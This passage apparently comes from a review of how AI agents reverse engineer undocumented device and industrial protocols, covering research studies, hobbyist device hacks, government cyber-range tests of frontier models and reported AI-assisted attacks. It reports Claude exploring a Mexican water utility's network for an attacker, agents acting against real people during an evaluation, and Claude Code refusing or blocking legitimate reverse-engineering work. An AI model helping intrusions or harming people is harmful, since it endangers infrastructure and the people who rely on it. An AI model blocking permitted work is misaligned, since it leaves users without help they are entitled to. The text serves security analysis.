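In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis*, Hasui, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026) dealt with the memory problem more convincingly by changing values inside a known program and checking whether the model reported the old values or the new ones.

The study, from June 2026, had a defensive purpose. Malware analysts often receive a sample after its control server has disappeared, and without a server the sample may do nothing they can observe. The researchers wanted a model to work out the protocol from the compiled program and then write a substitute server for use on a closed network. They first tried Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, but these models invented parameters too often. They then used Anthropic's models through Claude Code, a command-line agent, which was connected to Ghidra, a free program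 that turns compiled code into an approximation of source code.

From the original Mirai program, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered all 20 items that Hasui and colleagues checked, including connection settings, message layout and command numbers. It also identified a gap in the command numbers. Hasui and colleagues present this as evidence that the model was reading the code, since a careless guess would have filled the gap. However, the public source code has the same gap, so the model could have memorized it.

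For the second experiment, the researchers changed the constant that opens a connection, an encryption key, the server's address and all ten command numbers. They started a fresh session with Claude Opus 4.7, which had since become available, and it eventually recovered every new value. Two of the new constants are hexadecimal numbers that spell out words and are so common in code that a model might guess them. But the command numbers were random, with about 10^24 possible assignments, so the model must have got them from the program.

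The researchers had to fix two problems to get this result. At first, the model reported the old server address because they had overlooked an encrypted copy of it in the program. They say the model decrypted that copy correctly, although recalling the address from memory would have given the same answer. The model also failed to find the new opening constant because its connection to Ghidra had no function for reading raw bytes at a given location. It succeeded once the researchers added one. A model's score can therefore depend as much on its tools as on its ability to reason.

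Hasui and colleagues conclude that the model can infer a protocol without relying on what it learned in training. Their experiment supports this for the protocol's values but not for its structure, because the list of changes does not include the message layout. The model could have learned in training that Mirai contains an opening constant and a table of commands, and roughly what the code around them looks like, which would make the task easier than working out a new design.

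The tests with the substitute server provide evidence that the recovered protocol was accurate enough to operate the program, at least in short tests. An F1 score cannot provide this evidence. For seven of the ten commands, both the original and the modified version of the sample behaved as they did with the original server. Two of the other three commands needed services that the closed network did not have, and the third depended on replies from the target machine. Hasui and colleagues tested no other malware family.

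Hasui and colleagues also mention RIoTMAN, an earlier tool that uses no language model. It adjusts its replies to what a sample does, and it got about 79% of 3,024 samples past the stage of waiting for a server. That test was far broader than theirs, which covered two versions of one program, and it shows that an analyst can sometimes get a program to act without fully understanding its protocol. Their method has the advantage of producing a written description of the protocol, including commands the analyst has not yet tried.

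### Working from traffic alone

Experiments that give a model only messages are much rarer. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* covers 48 peer-reviewed studies published up to July 1, 2026, and only one of them, by Yang and colleagues (2026), uses raw bytes as its main input. That study adds retrieved protocol knowledge to messages from proprietary industrial protocols.

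Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model from May 2025, and compared it with the original DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Qwen3-235B. They evaluated the output against correct answers and with the help of experts. According to the survey, they did not release their system, and the survey does not give their scores.

Of the studies in the survey, this one comes closest to an outsider listening to an unfamiliar controller, but the comparison is limited in two ways. The researchers had correct answers to score against, so somebody already knew the formats. The retrieved knowledge could also help a great deal if a vendor had built its protocol from familiar parts. A real outsider would have the same help, so the advantage is fair, but a high score would not show that the model could handle an unusual design.

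Only three of the 48 studies use agents. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), applies Qwen2.5-72b to malware protocols but works from decompiled code. Most of the other 45 give a model fixed instructions and collect its answer. The survey leaves out preprints and relies heavily on words in titles, so it probably misses some relevant work. *Reverse Engineering Protokol DVR Legacy Berbasis LLM* (Putra, Huizen and Hostiadi, 2026), for instance, addresses old digital video recorders, many of which still use proprietary protocols and work only with the manufacturer's own client.

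### Where reverse-engineering agents get stuck

The experiments on protocols mostly report a final score, which does not show how an agent went wrong. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, September 2026) examines each attempt from start to finish, but uses 88 puzzles from security competitions instead of protocols. An agent gets a compiled program and has to find a hidden string, typically by working out what the program does with its input.

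Solving these puzzles resembles recovering a protocol from a receiving program, since in both cases the agent must find out what the code will accept. The puzzles could be harder because their designers often disguise the code, which the maker of a pump controller may not bother to do. But they could also be easier, because a puzzle has one definite answer and an automatic check, whereas a device may accept a message without showing whether the agent has understood it.

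The team tested four Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7, and five models from the GPT-5 family. With the standard prompt, Opus 4.7 solved the most puzzles (62%) and the coding model Codex 5.3 the fewest (45%). Larger and newer models were not consistently better. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.5 by about 11 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5, and the small GPT-5 nano did slightly better than the full GPT-5.

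Benkraouda and colleagues divided the work into eight stages, from a first look at the file to the correct answer. Simple rules can detect some stages, such as building a program to compute the answer. A separate language model judged the stages that require understanding. It read the record of the attempt without being told whether the attempt had succeeded, and it had to quote evidence for every stage it credited. One of the researchers checked 60 of these decisions and agreed with 53. In six of the seven disagreements, the judging model had been too strict, so the results may slightly understate how much the agents understood.

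On hard puzzles, the agents usually recovered the program's structure but then got stuck working out what the code was doing and which conditions a valid input had to meet. Codex 5.3 completed the largest share of stages of any model, yet it solved the fewest puzzles and gave up in 98% of its failed attempts. In the attempts that the researchers read closely, it used the tools well and wrote working scripts but could not turn the results into an answer.

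When the researchers raised limits or told agents to persist, the agents solved only 10–15% of the puzzles they had previously failed, even though half of the 852 failed attempts had ended because the agent used up its budget. On the harder of the two puzzle collections, the median successful attempt took 1.9 minutes and the median failed attempt took 12.2 minutes. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, and Opus 4.7 solved fewer puzzles at higher reasoning settings.

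Memorization also complicates these results. The puzzles come from two public collections, picoCTF and the harder NYU-CTF. Models could produce some of picoCTF's hidden strings from the puzzle descriptions, without seeing the program, but the researchers found very little of this in NYU-CTF. When they renamed or reworded puzzles without changing the difficulty, the agents still solved most of the ones they had solved before. With the standard prompt, Opus 4.7 solved 93% of the picoCTF puzzles and 48% of the NYU-CTF ones. Memorization accounts for an unknown part of that gap, because NYU-CTF is both harder and less familiar.

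## Case reports: agents applied to undocumented devices

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers already knew the right answers. During 2026, hobbyists and engineers also used agents on devices they owned whose protocols the makers had never published, and several wrote about it. They had no correct format to score a guess against, so they judged success by whether the device did what they wanted. In one way this is stricter than an F1 score, because a device may reject a message that is almost right. But the test covers only the functions that somebody tried.

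### Learning from the maker's own software

The most detailed account, Humphries's *You Bought It, They Bricked It*, concerns Apple's AirPort routers. Apple has retired the routers and is ending support for AirPort Utility, the program owners need to configure them, on its newest operating systems. Humphries describes using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to recover the routers' encrypted management protocol and write a replacement program.

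He first asked Codex to reconstruct the source code of AirPort Utility from the compiled program. This went slowly, because even the code for a button was mixed with graphics code unrelated to routers, and he had no easy way to check the result against a router's behavior. So he ran the program instead, clicked through its screens by hand, and recorded screenshots, the operating system's text description of the visible controls, and a network trace. Codex used the time stamps to match each click with the messages that followed it.

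The first trace was unreadable because it was encrypted. Codex followed the relevant code into Apple's private software libraries, used a debugger to see which encryption routines ran, and captured the keys for each session. It could then use the keys to decrypt the recordings. This was possible because Humphries controlled one end of the connection. He needed the decompiled code only for this step.

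Codex then wrote its own client and repeated every recorded task with it. A checking program compared the client's messages with those of AirPort Utility, ignoring differences that should not matter, such as timestamps. At first the checker ignored too much. When setting up a new router, AirPort Utility writes a group of settings in one batch, but Codex's client wrote them in three. Codex judged the two equivalent, and the recording alone could not have shown whether the grouping mattered, but the router rejected the three-part version.

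The client also failed on an older model that used a different version of the protocol, so Humphries bought four more routers and made new recordings. He ended up with about 57,000 packets from six models, covering roughly 184 operations, and Codex went through about 870 rounds of replaying and revising. The client produced equivalent messages for every recorded task. Humphries also confirmed that configuration changes, restarts, resets, firmware installation and disk erasure worked on the physical routers.

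He estimates that repeating the recovery, now that the method exists, would take four to five days of human work, compared with the months he expects it would take by hand. The four to five days are not how long the first recovery took, and he also gave Codex other people's earlier work on parts of the older protocol version. The estimate is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

Recorded traffic mattered even more for a film scanner. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to reverse engineer hardware*, Schaller (2026) describes buying a model that Linux supported, then finding that the maker had changed the chip inside. He tried to write a driver with Claude Code, made no progress, and gave up for a few months. Then he read a post by someone who had fixed a mouse driver by giving an agent full control of a Windows machine. Schaller had Claude set up a similar system in which the maker's driver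 ran in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) connected to the real scanner, while software outside the virtual machine recorded the USB traffic.

Schaller had his first recognisable scan within a few hours and a nearly perfect driver, including infrared scanning, some days later. He thinks that improvements to Claude Code probably helped as well, but we can't tell from his experience how much each of the two causes contributed. He could check the result by comparing the scan with the negative. By the time he finished, somebody else had added support for the scanner to the standard Linux scanning software, so Linux users would have had a driver without him.

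Recorded traffic was nearly enough to work out the protocol here, but only because the agent could generate as much as it needed. It was useful to run the maker's driver, whereas Codex also had to read Apple's program to get past the encryption. Schaller's method is to perform the same operation with the maker's driver and the new one, record both, and treat the differences as a list of bugs. This doesn't work for a camera built into a laptop, which has no USB connection to record. For that camera, the agent used configuration data from Windows and produced an improved driver in a day.

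A tool called usb-rea makes recordings of USB traffic easier to interpret. *Reverse Engineer That USB Device In Style* (Williams, 2026) explains that the user marks each action in the recording and tries at least three values of every setting, so that the corresponding fields vary. An agent can take over the analysis. But the manufacturer's driver still has to run during the recording, so the tool can't help with a device whose software has already stopped working.

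### Starting from firmware

Chaz Schlarp left much more of the work to the agent. He is a senior security engineer at Amazon, according to TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* (August 2026). In *Everything I own, owned*, he describes giving Claude Opus 5 the firmware (the software inside a device) and the update program for each of five accessories. The agent had to document the update protocol, its protections and any hidden functions. It could communicate with the attached device, but at first only in ways that did not change it.

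| Device | Agent's working time | Prompts from Schlarp | Protection of firmware updates | What he tested on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 3.7 hours | 33 | Integrity check | Modified firmware that keeps the recording light off |
| Monitor | 1.2 hours | 13 | Simple checksum | Display controls, but no modified firmware |
| Microphone | 4.2 hours | 32 | No real protection | A web page that sends it commands |
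| Video capture dongle | 1.5 hours | 10 | None | A new firmware updater |
| Wi-Fi light | 2.4 hours | 10 | Digital signature | Modified firmware that changes the light's name |

The work took about 13 hours of agent time and 98 prompts over two weeks of evenings. Schlarp started the job on the dongle before going to bed and found it finished in the morning. For the microphone, the agent had to find the firmware first, so it installed the maker's Windows software on Linux, located the update server and downloaded the file. The microphone accepts 48 commands in readable text. It has four levels of access, but a user only has to name a level to get it.

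The light's maker signs its firmware so that the light can reject updates from anyone else. The signature check works, but the light's other functions keep running during an update. The agent found that anyone on the same network could use one of these functions to change the light's memory and switch the check off. Schlarp confirmed this with his own modified firmware. He has told the makers of all five devices what he found.

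Some of these results are better verified than others. Schlarp calls the published documentation "generated-slop" and says that the agent checked most, but not all, of it against real hardware. He also wanted to remove a reminder that the monitor displays, and the agent located the part of the firmware to change. Because the monitor was expensive, he had not dared to install the change, so the patch is untested.

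Schlarp worries about malware that spreads into accessories by itself. He argues that it has been held back because every model must be reverse engineered separately and testing the result requires the hardware. An agent can now do much of the reverse engineering, and malware on an infected computer already has access to the attached hardware. But in his own experiments, a person decided what to try and checked whether the webcam's light had gone out. Without a second webcam, malware would also have to test its changes on the victim's only one, and breaking it may attract attention.

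### Devices that depend on a maker's server

In the case that received the most attention, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a game controller. He used Claude Code to work out DJI's protocols and built a control app, according to Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of a February 2026 article from The Verge. When the app connected to DJI's servers, about 7,000 vacuums responded.

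The vacuums use MQTT, a public protocol in which devices send messages to a central server called a broker. Each message belongs to a topic, and the broker forwards it to every client subscribed to that topic. As DroneXL (2026) points out, this is secure only if the broker controls which clients may subscribe to which topics. Azdoufal had extracted the token that authorized his own vacuum to connect. DJI's broker accepted the token and then let him receive everybody's messages. The connections were encrypted, as DJI has stressed, but this did not prevent the exposure because the encryption ended at the broker, which sent the contents to any client it had accepted.

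A reporter for The Verge at first suspected that the AI had hallucinated the robots. In a live demonstration, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. The reporter then gave him only the serial number of a colleague's vacuum. With it, Azdoufal could tell that the vacuum was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. This is the best check in any of the cases, because someone other than Azdoufal chose the target and knew the answer. The demonstration did not cover remote driving or the camera, because DJI had already blocked access to those features on other people's vacuums. Azdoufal says he had tested them earlier with a friend.

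By the next morning, Azdoufal's access had ended. DJI attributed the fault to "a backend permission validation issue" and said that two updates, on February 8 and 10, had fixed it. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that by late February DJI had also closed a separate flaw, which let an owner view the vacuum's video without the PIN. DJI paid a researcher $30,000 for a single discovery, and Azdoufal showed The Verge the payment email.

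In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) presented the incident as a warning about AI and cybersecurity. The agent mattered because it gave a working client to a man who is not a security professional. But the weakness was on DJI's server, and anyone who had written such a client by hand could have found it. If the broker had checked permissions properly, the same client would have controlled only one vacuum. It is unclear what evidence the agent used, because Android Authority reported that Claude Code analysed DJI's app, while PC Gamer reported that it analysed the vacuum's traffic.

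*Teaching Home Assistant to Talk to My Litter Box* (Tulsiani, 2026) describes reverse engineering an automatic litter box and mentions no AI agent, so it provides a comparison. Tulsiani first recorded the traffic of the maker's phone app. He could read most of it, but the server rejected copies of the requests he sent. Each request carried a signature that kept changing, and he could not work out the formula from the recorded values. He then decompiled the app, searched the code for the signature's name, and found both the formula and how the app obtains its signing key.

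Tulsiani had to find the cleaning command separately, because pressing the button in the app produced no new web request. He ruled out Bluetooth as the whole explanation, since the app also worked away from home. He found that one of the requests the app sends at startup logs in to an MQTT broker. He connected to the broker, pressed the button again, and saw a binary message arrive, which he then had to decode.

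Tulsiani followed much the same route as Codex did with the AirPort routers. Both learned what they could from recordings and turned to the program when a cryptographic step blocked them. An agent could save time on such a job, but the litter box shows that one patient programmer could already do it. The signature gave the maker little protection, because anyone with the app has the means to produce it. Tulsiani's client still needed a valid account to pass the login, which is a separate check.

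*Reverse Engineering My Coway Air Purifier to Ditch the Cloud* (Goldman, 2026) describes a job that Scott Goldman had put off for years. He wanted to control his air purifier without the maker's unreliable servers, but expected it to check a server's certificate, which proves the server's identity, and refuse to connect to one he ran himself. He also dreaded setting up a network to intercept the traffic, which he had found tedious before. He writes that a language model can do that setup unattended in minutes.

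The purifier's certificate check was weak. Tom's Hardware's *Dev hacks Coway air purifier to cut it off from the cloud* reports that the purifier downloads a certificate over an unencrypted connection, which allowed Goldman's home server to take the place of Coway's. The purifier did not properly check which server it was connected to, whereas with the vacuum, DJI's server did not properly check what a client was allowed to see. Neither fault was in the message format, but a person has to understand the messages to make much use of either.

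### The work that people still did

Humphries writes that once a model can easily produce plausible explanations, the hard part is finding out which one is correct. Some of that work was physical, because Codex left some routers in states from which he had to reset them by hand. Some of its experiments also made routers on his network advertise poorly secured Wi-Fi, and he concluded that an isolated network would have been safer. The recordings from the first router contained no sign that an older router model used a different version of the protocol, so a person had to notice the gap. Humphries found it by trying an older router.

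The maker's software made the checking much easier. With a working copy of the official program, an agent can partly settle equivalence questions that it cannot settle from the device alone, because it can perform any task with both the official program and its own and compare the messages. AirPort Utility and the scanner's Windows driver both served this purpose. An outsider without the official software must judge from the device's behaviour. Anyone can see whether a scanner's picture is right, but even a correct reading from an unlabelled register in a pump controller may look like any other number.

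### Tools that connect agents to disassemblers

Reverse Engineer Anything is a free program that lets agents such as Claude Code and Codex operate disassemblers, which turn a compiled program into readable machine instructions, and decompilers such as Ghidra. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) reported in October that the project had more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a measure of interest that doesn't show how many users got a result.

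Botmonster Tech's *Reverse Engineer Anything lets your AI agent read any app* (2026) describes the project's best evidence, which comes from a 1996 computer game. The agent had to work out how a brick's position on the screen determines whether its sound comes from the left or the right. The decompiler wrongly showed a function that takes no input. The agent went back to the machine instructions, found the input, and wrote a six-line replacement. The replacement matched the original in all 3,205 test cases and compiled to the same 63 bytes with the game's original compiler. This check is unusually strict, but it covers only one small function that the project chose to show.

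On a simple app, however, an agent that worked only from screenshots did almost as well as one with REA. This is less surprising given the AirPort case, where Humphries got most of what he needed from the running program and used Ghidra mainly for the encryption. A disassembler is most useful for studying behavior that a program doesn't display, and a simple app may have very little of it.

### Which attempts become known

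People write about the devices they managed to control, and nobody has counted the attempts, so half a dozen success stories could come from ten attempts or from a thousand. Willison (2026) observes that trying and failing to automate something takes less effort with coding agents. If so, people will start more projects and abandon more of them, and the number of published successes can rise even if the success rate falls. Schaller's first attempt shows how easily failures go unreported. He would probably never have blogged about his months without progress if he had not come across the post about the mouse driver.

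The hardware blog lab-notes lists an attempt, marked as a work in progress, to decrypt a radio protocol from the network equipment maker Ubiquiti. The plan is to get as far as possible using Claude for program analysis before buying any hardware.

AI companies also influence which attempts succeed. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) reported in November that Claude Code had begun refusing such work and that OpenAI had restricted or banned the accounts of some Codex users. An OpenAI engineer replied that the blocks were mostly accidental, that the company does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude also refused to help Goldman, but ChatGPT agreed to. A refusal is not evidence that a model lacks the ability. Some users told Koebler they were switching to models from other sources that would not lock them out, so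 the restrictions may change which models people use more than what they attempt.

The devices are a favourable sample because most are consumer products, and their owners could get the maker's app, driver or firmware and experiment without asking anyone. Four of Schlarp's five accessories had no meaningful protection against modified firmware. He also mentions gaining control of a commercial Dell display and of an Eaton uninterruptible power supply, which keeps equipment running when the mains fails. The power supply is the closest thing to industrial equipment in these accounts, but he has not documented how he gained control of it.

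## Attack simulations and reported attacks

Schlarp could check his work by looking at the webcam on his desk. But an attacker who wants to damage a waterworks starts outside the network, can't experiment freely, and has to learn much more than the message format. An agent that recovers protocols helps this attacker only if the protocol is one of the obstacles.

### What an industrial attacker has to find out

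*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a study published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, examined how machine learning might change attacks on physical equipment. It listed proprietary protocols among the reasons such attacks are hard, along with the unusual structure of industrial systems and their mix of office and plant technology. Cary and Cebul thought machine learning could change how hard these attacks are.

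They divide an attack into two stages. The attacker first breaks into an organisation's ordinary computers and then crosses into the network that runs the machinery. The second stage requires a nearly complete understanding of the plant, which the industry calls process comprehension. To burst a pipeline, for example, an attacker would have to know not only which protocol the pumps use, but also how much pressure it takes, where the pipeline is on the network, which pumps serve it and what safety features are in place.

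Attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting, and a mistake can expose or stop the attack. In 2014, malware that could gather information about industrial networks reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown, which exposed it. In 2017, malware aimed at the safety controllers of a Saudi oil and gas plant contained an error that made the safety system shut the plant down, so the attackers never got the control they wanted.

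The Saudi attack is also the best-known case in which attackers needed an unpublished protocol. FireEye, the security company that investigated, noted that the safety controllers used a proprietary, undocumented protocol and inferred that the attackers had reverse engineered it. They did this years before AI agents could have helped, but the attack then failed because of a programming error.

Cary and Cebul describe three uses of machine learning: modelling a plant so that attackers can rehearse, generating false sensor readings, and hiding an attack from detection systems that use machine learning themselves. None of these recovers a protocol, so although they named the protocol barrier, they did not predict that machines would remove it. They expected rehearsal to help advanced groups fail less often, but not to help less sophisticated attackers. Agents have since helped beginners in other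 ways, and the title of RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* states the opposite expectation.

### Simulated company and plant networks

Most tests of agents as attackers use cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising or testing attack and defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built one called "The Last Ones" that imitates a company network. A complete attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Another range, "Cooling Tower", imitates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

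In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones but could not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary IT section, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck there too. These failures therefore provide almost no evidence about how well either model could handle an industrial controller.

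A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes. In July, AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives Kimi K3's results on a 32-step corporate network that matches the description of The Last Ones.

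| Model | The Last Ones: complete attacks | Average steps, out of 32 | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 | not given |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 | not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given | not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | not given |

Ten attempts are too few to measure small improvements. A model with a constant 45% chance of finishing would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often, so luck could explain the rise from three to six. The Cooling Tower result is harder to dismiss, because no model had finished that range before. It shows that an agent can carry an attack through the office side of a small simulated plant and on to the control system.

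AISI's post gives the number of completions but does not describe how the model handled the controller's messages, so the completions don't show that it worked out an unknown protocol. If the range used a familiar protocol such as Modbus, the model could have relied on knowledge from training.

The closest thing to a separate result for reverse engineering comes from an earlier report, published in March 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. At that time, the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt, but none could finish it. Their performance fell sharply in phases for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering. SEMPRE's results are consistent with this, since its labels got much worse when the prompt told the model to ignore what it knew about a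 protocol.

This weakness has probably shrunk. AISI also has shorter tasks that test skills such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites. By May, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones, which take experts more than eight hours each, on every attempt. But AISI combines the skills in one measure, so it is unclear how much reverse engineering those six tasks involve.

### A network with no planted way in

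The Last Ones is weakly defended, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy, a harder range, has stronger protection and no deliberate route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents started with a connection to the network but no account on its Windows systems. Their goal was administrative control of the research department's machines, and AISI gave them no hints on how to get it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

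*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The five hours in the title presumably refer to an unusually quick run, given the median run time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate on this range is unlikely to be below about 78%.

This range result is the most relevant to protocols. Zorz reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Their work drew partly on protocol analysis, and AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges. An agent facing an undocumented device would have to work similarly. However, a Windows network runs largely on protocols that Microsoft now documents and that Samba implements in public source code. The agents were probably looking for unexpected behaviour in known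 protocols, which requires skill but is a different task from working out an unknown protocol.

A mistake in the router's configuration also gave the agents an easier start than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. The network had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most organisations have.

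Even so, the result casts some doubt on Woodward and Rogoyski's claim in August that AI scales up the exploitation of existing gaps but does not yet create access where basic security is sound. It also seems to conflict with Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an independent test which found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. "Hardened" may mean different things in the two tests. The misconfigured router could also explain part of the difference, but AISI would have to fix the mistake and repeat the runs to find out.

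### Interfaces that no page links to

AgentCyberRange (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026), a public benchmark, tests more directly whether agents can find interfaces they haven't been told about. It contains 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. In the web tasks, the agent receives only the application's address. It has to discover pages and functions that may not be visible, infer what inputs they accept, and find the flaws.

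This resembles protocol inference on a small scale. The agent can already use HTTP, but it has to work out which requests the application accepts and what their parameters mean. The DJI vacuums posed a similar problem, because DJI had not published the contents of their MQTT messages.

GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the best of the six systems tested, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the internal network tasks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. For the web tasks, these hints could include the addresses of the vulnerable functions and the type of flaw at each. The agent therefore solved about half as many web tasks when it had to work out for itself where to look and what to look for. Even with the hints, it failed to solve two-thirds of the web tasks, so the missing information was not the only obstacle in those tasks.

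Liu and colleagues report that the agents often missed hidden functions and that results varied between repeated runs of the same task. This variation may matter little to an attacker who can try a hundred targets, but it matters a great deal to one targeting a particular plant, where a failed attempt can alert the operators. The agents also found flaws that the researchers had not known about, including one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, so agents with low average scores can still occasionally produce valuable results.

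Liu and colleagues excluded from the benchmark any vulnerability that an agent could trigger only by knowing details hidden in the source code, such as the private names of software components. Working out such details is the hardest form of inference, and leaving it out is reasonable for a test of outside attackers. However, the exclusion also removes some of the cases in which an attack's success would have depended on recovering hidden rules.

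### When somebody defends the network

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. A real company might disconnect a compromised machine within minutes or fail to notice it for months.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking AI agent against several simulated networks, first unopposed and then against AI agents that secured the machines, watched for intrusions and responded. On a network of six machines and another of 30, the best defensive arrangement reduced the share of targets the attacker captured from 100% to zero. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker captured all 16 machines when unopposed and none against a defender. The defender was less effective in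 a company scenario, where the attacker advanced at a third of its unopposed speed and still captured a little over half as many machines as it had without a defender.

These figures combine two effects, because the defending agents repaired weaknesses as well as reacting to the attacker. A network whose owner had made the same repairs beforehand might have done almost as well without a defending agent. Several of the researchers work for a developer of such agents, but one of that developer's own models did badly. In the company scenario, it detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model did, yet the attacker still compromised 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. The model had not changed the stolen passwords and had locked itself out.

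Agents may be improving faster at attacking than at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. This could be a serious weakness for an agent that has to learn a protocol by probing, which is already easy to notice.

No published score from these ranges isolates protocol inference. AISI counts steps and completed attacks, Liu and colleagues count solved tasks, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count captured targets. Field scores for tools such as SEMPRE measure how well a tool divides up messages, but not whether the result would help an attacker. A range's designers could measure how much inference affects attack success by testing agents with and without a full description of the controller's protocol. If agents succeeded in 60% of runs with the description and 55% without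 it, inference would hardly be an obstacle, but if they succeeded in only 5% without it, inference would be the main obstacle. The hints in AgentCyberRange work roughly like this, but they reveal the location and type of a flaw rather than a message format.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people in a July incident. It had to make its tests safer before continuing them, and it resumed most of its testing around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

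### Siemens controllers and a library that already existed

Real attacks happen outside the artificial conditions of a cyber range, but investigators see only the ones that someone detects. In August 2026, five US agencies responsible for security, law enforcement, energy and the environment warned that attackers were using AI to write tools for Siemens S7 controllers. These controllers read sensors and operate machinery in factories, power systems and waterworks.

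According to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers looked for controllers reachable from the internet, many of them with outdated software or weak passwords. The AI-written scripts used an existing open-source library to communicate over S7comm. They could read and change a controller's memory, settings and program, and looked like ordinary monitoring tools.

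People had reverse engineered S7comm years earlier and published the result as free software, so these attackers had a working client without having to infer the protocol themselves. An imperfect format inferred by a tool such as SEMPRE would have been less useful to them than this client.

The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools. They give no measurements, but the claim is plausible because agents are good at writing programs that use a documented library. It also conflicts with the broad conclusion of the 2020 forecast that less sophisticated attackers would gain nothing. Here, AI replaced programming skill and some knowledge of Siemens equipment.

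The attackers still had to learn what the controllers were doing, because a library can return the number in a memory location but not which valve depends on it. The agencies think the attackers were reading memory partly to understand the sites in preparation for later disruption, and describe the activity so far as reconnaissance and practice. Attackers were already interested in this equipment before the August warning, and Siemens notes that a US advisory in April had flagged S7 controllers as possible targets.

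### A water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, analyses more than 350 of them, most of which were AI-written malicious scripts.

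The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server connecting the office network to industrial equipment and identified its purpose, although the attacker had told it nothing about industrial systems. It judged the server an important target, read the vendor's documentation and tried many likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further into the plant's systems.

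The case supports both sides of the dispute about what stops such attacks. Within hours, the agent supplied knowledge that the attacker apparently lacked, and Dragos expects attackers to need less skill as AI gets better at interpreting industrial protocols. But the attack failed at a password login, before any industrial protocol mattered. The server had an ordinary web interface and published documentation, so even a perfect ability to infer protocols would not have gotten the attacker in.

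Dragos concludes that AI has given attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but that it makes these systems more visible to intruders already in the office network. It recommends that operators monitor their industrial networks as well as trying to keep intruders out. Dragos sells monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The evidence about the failed login doesn't depend on the advice, though, and the files are an unusually complete record of what the agent tried.

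### Old methods at greater speed

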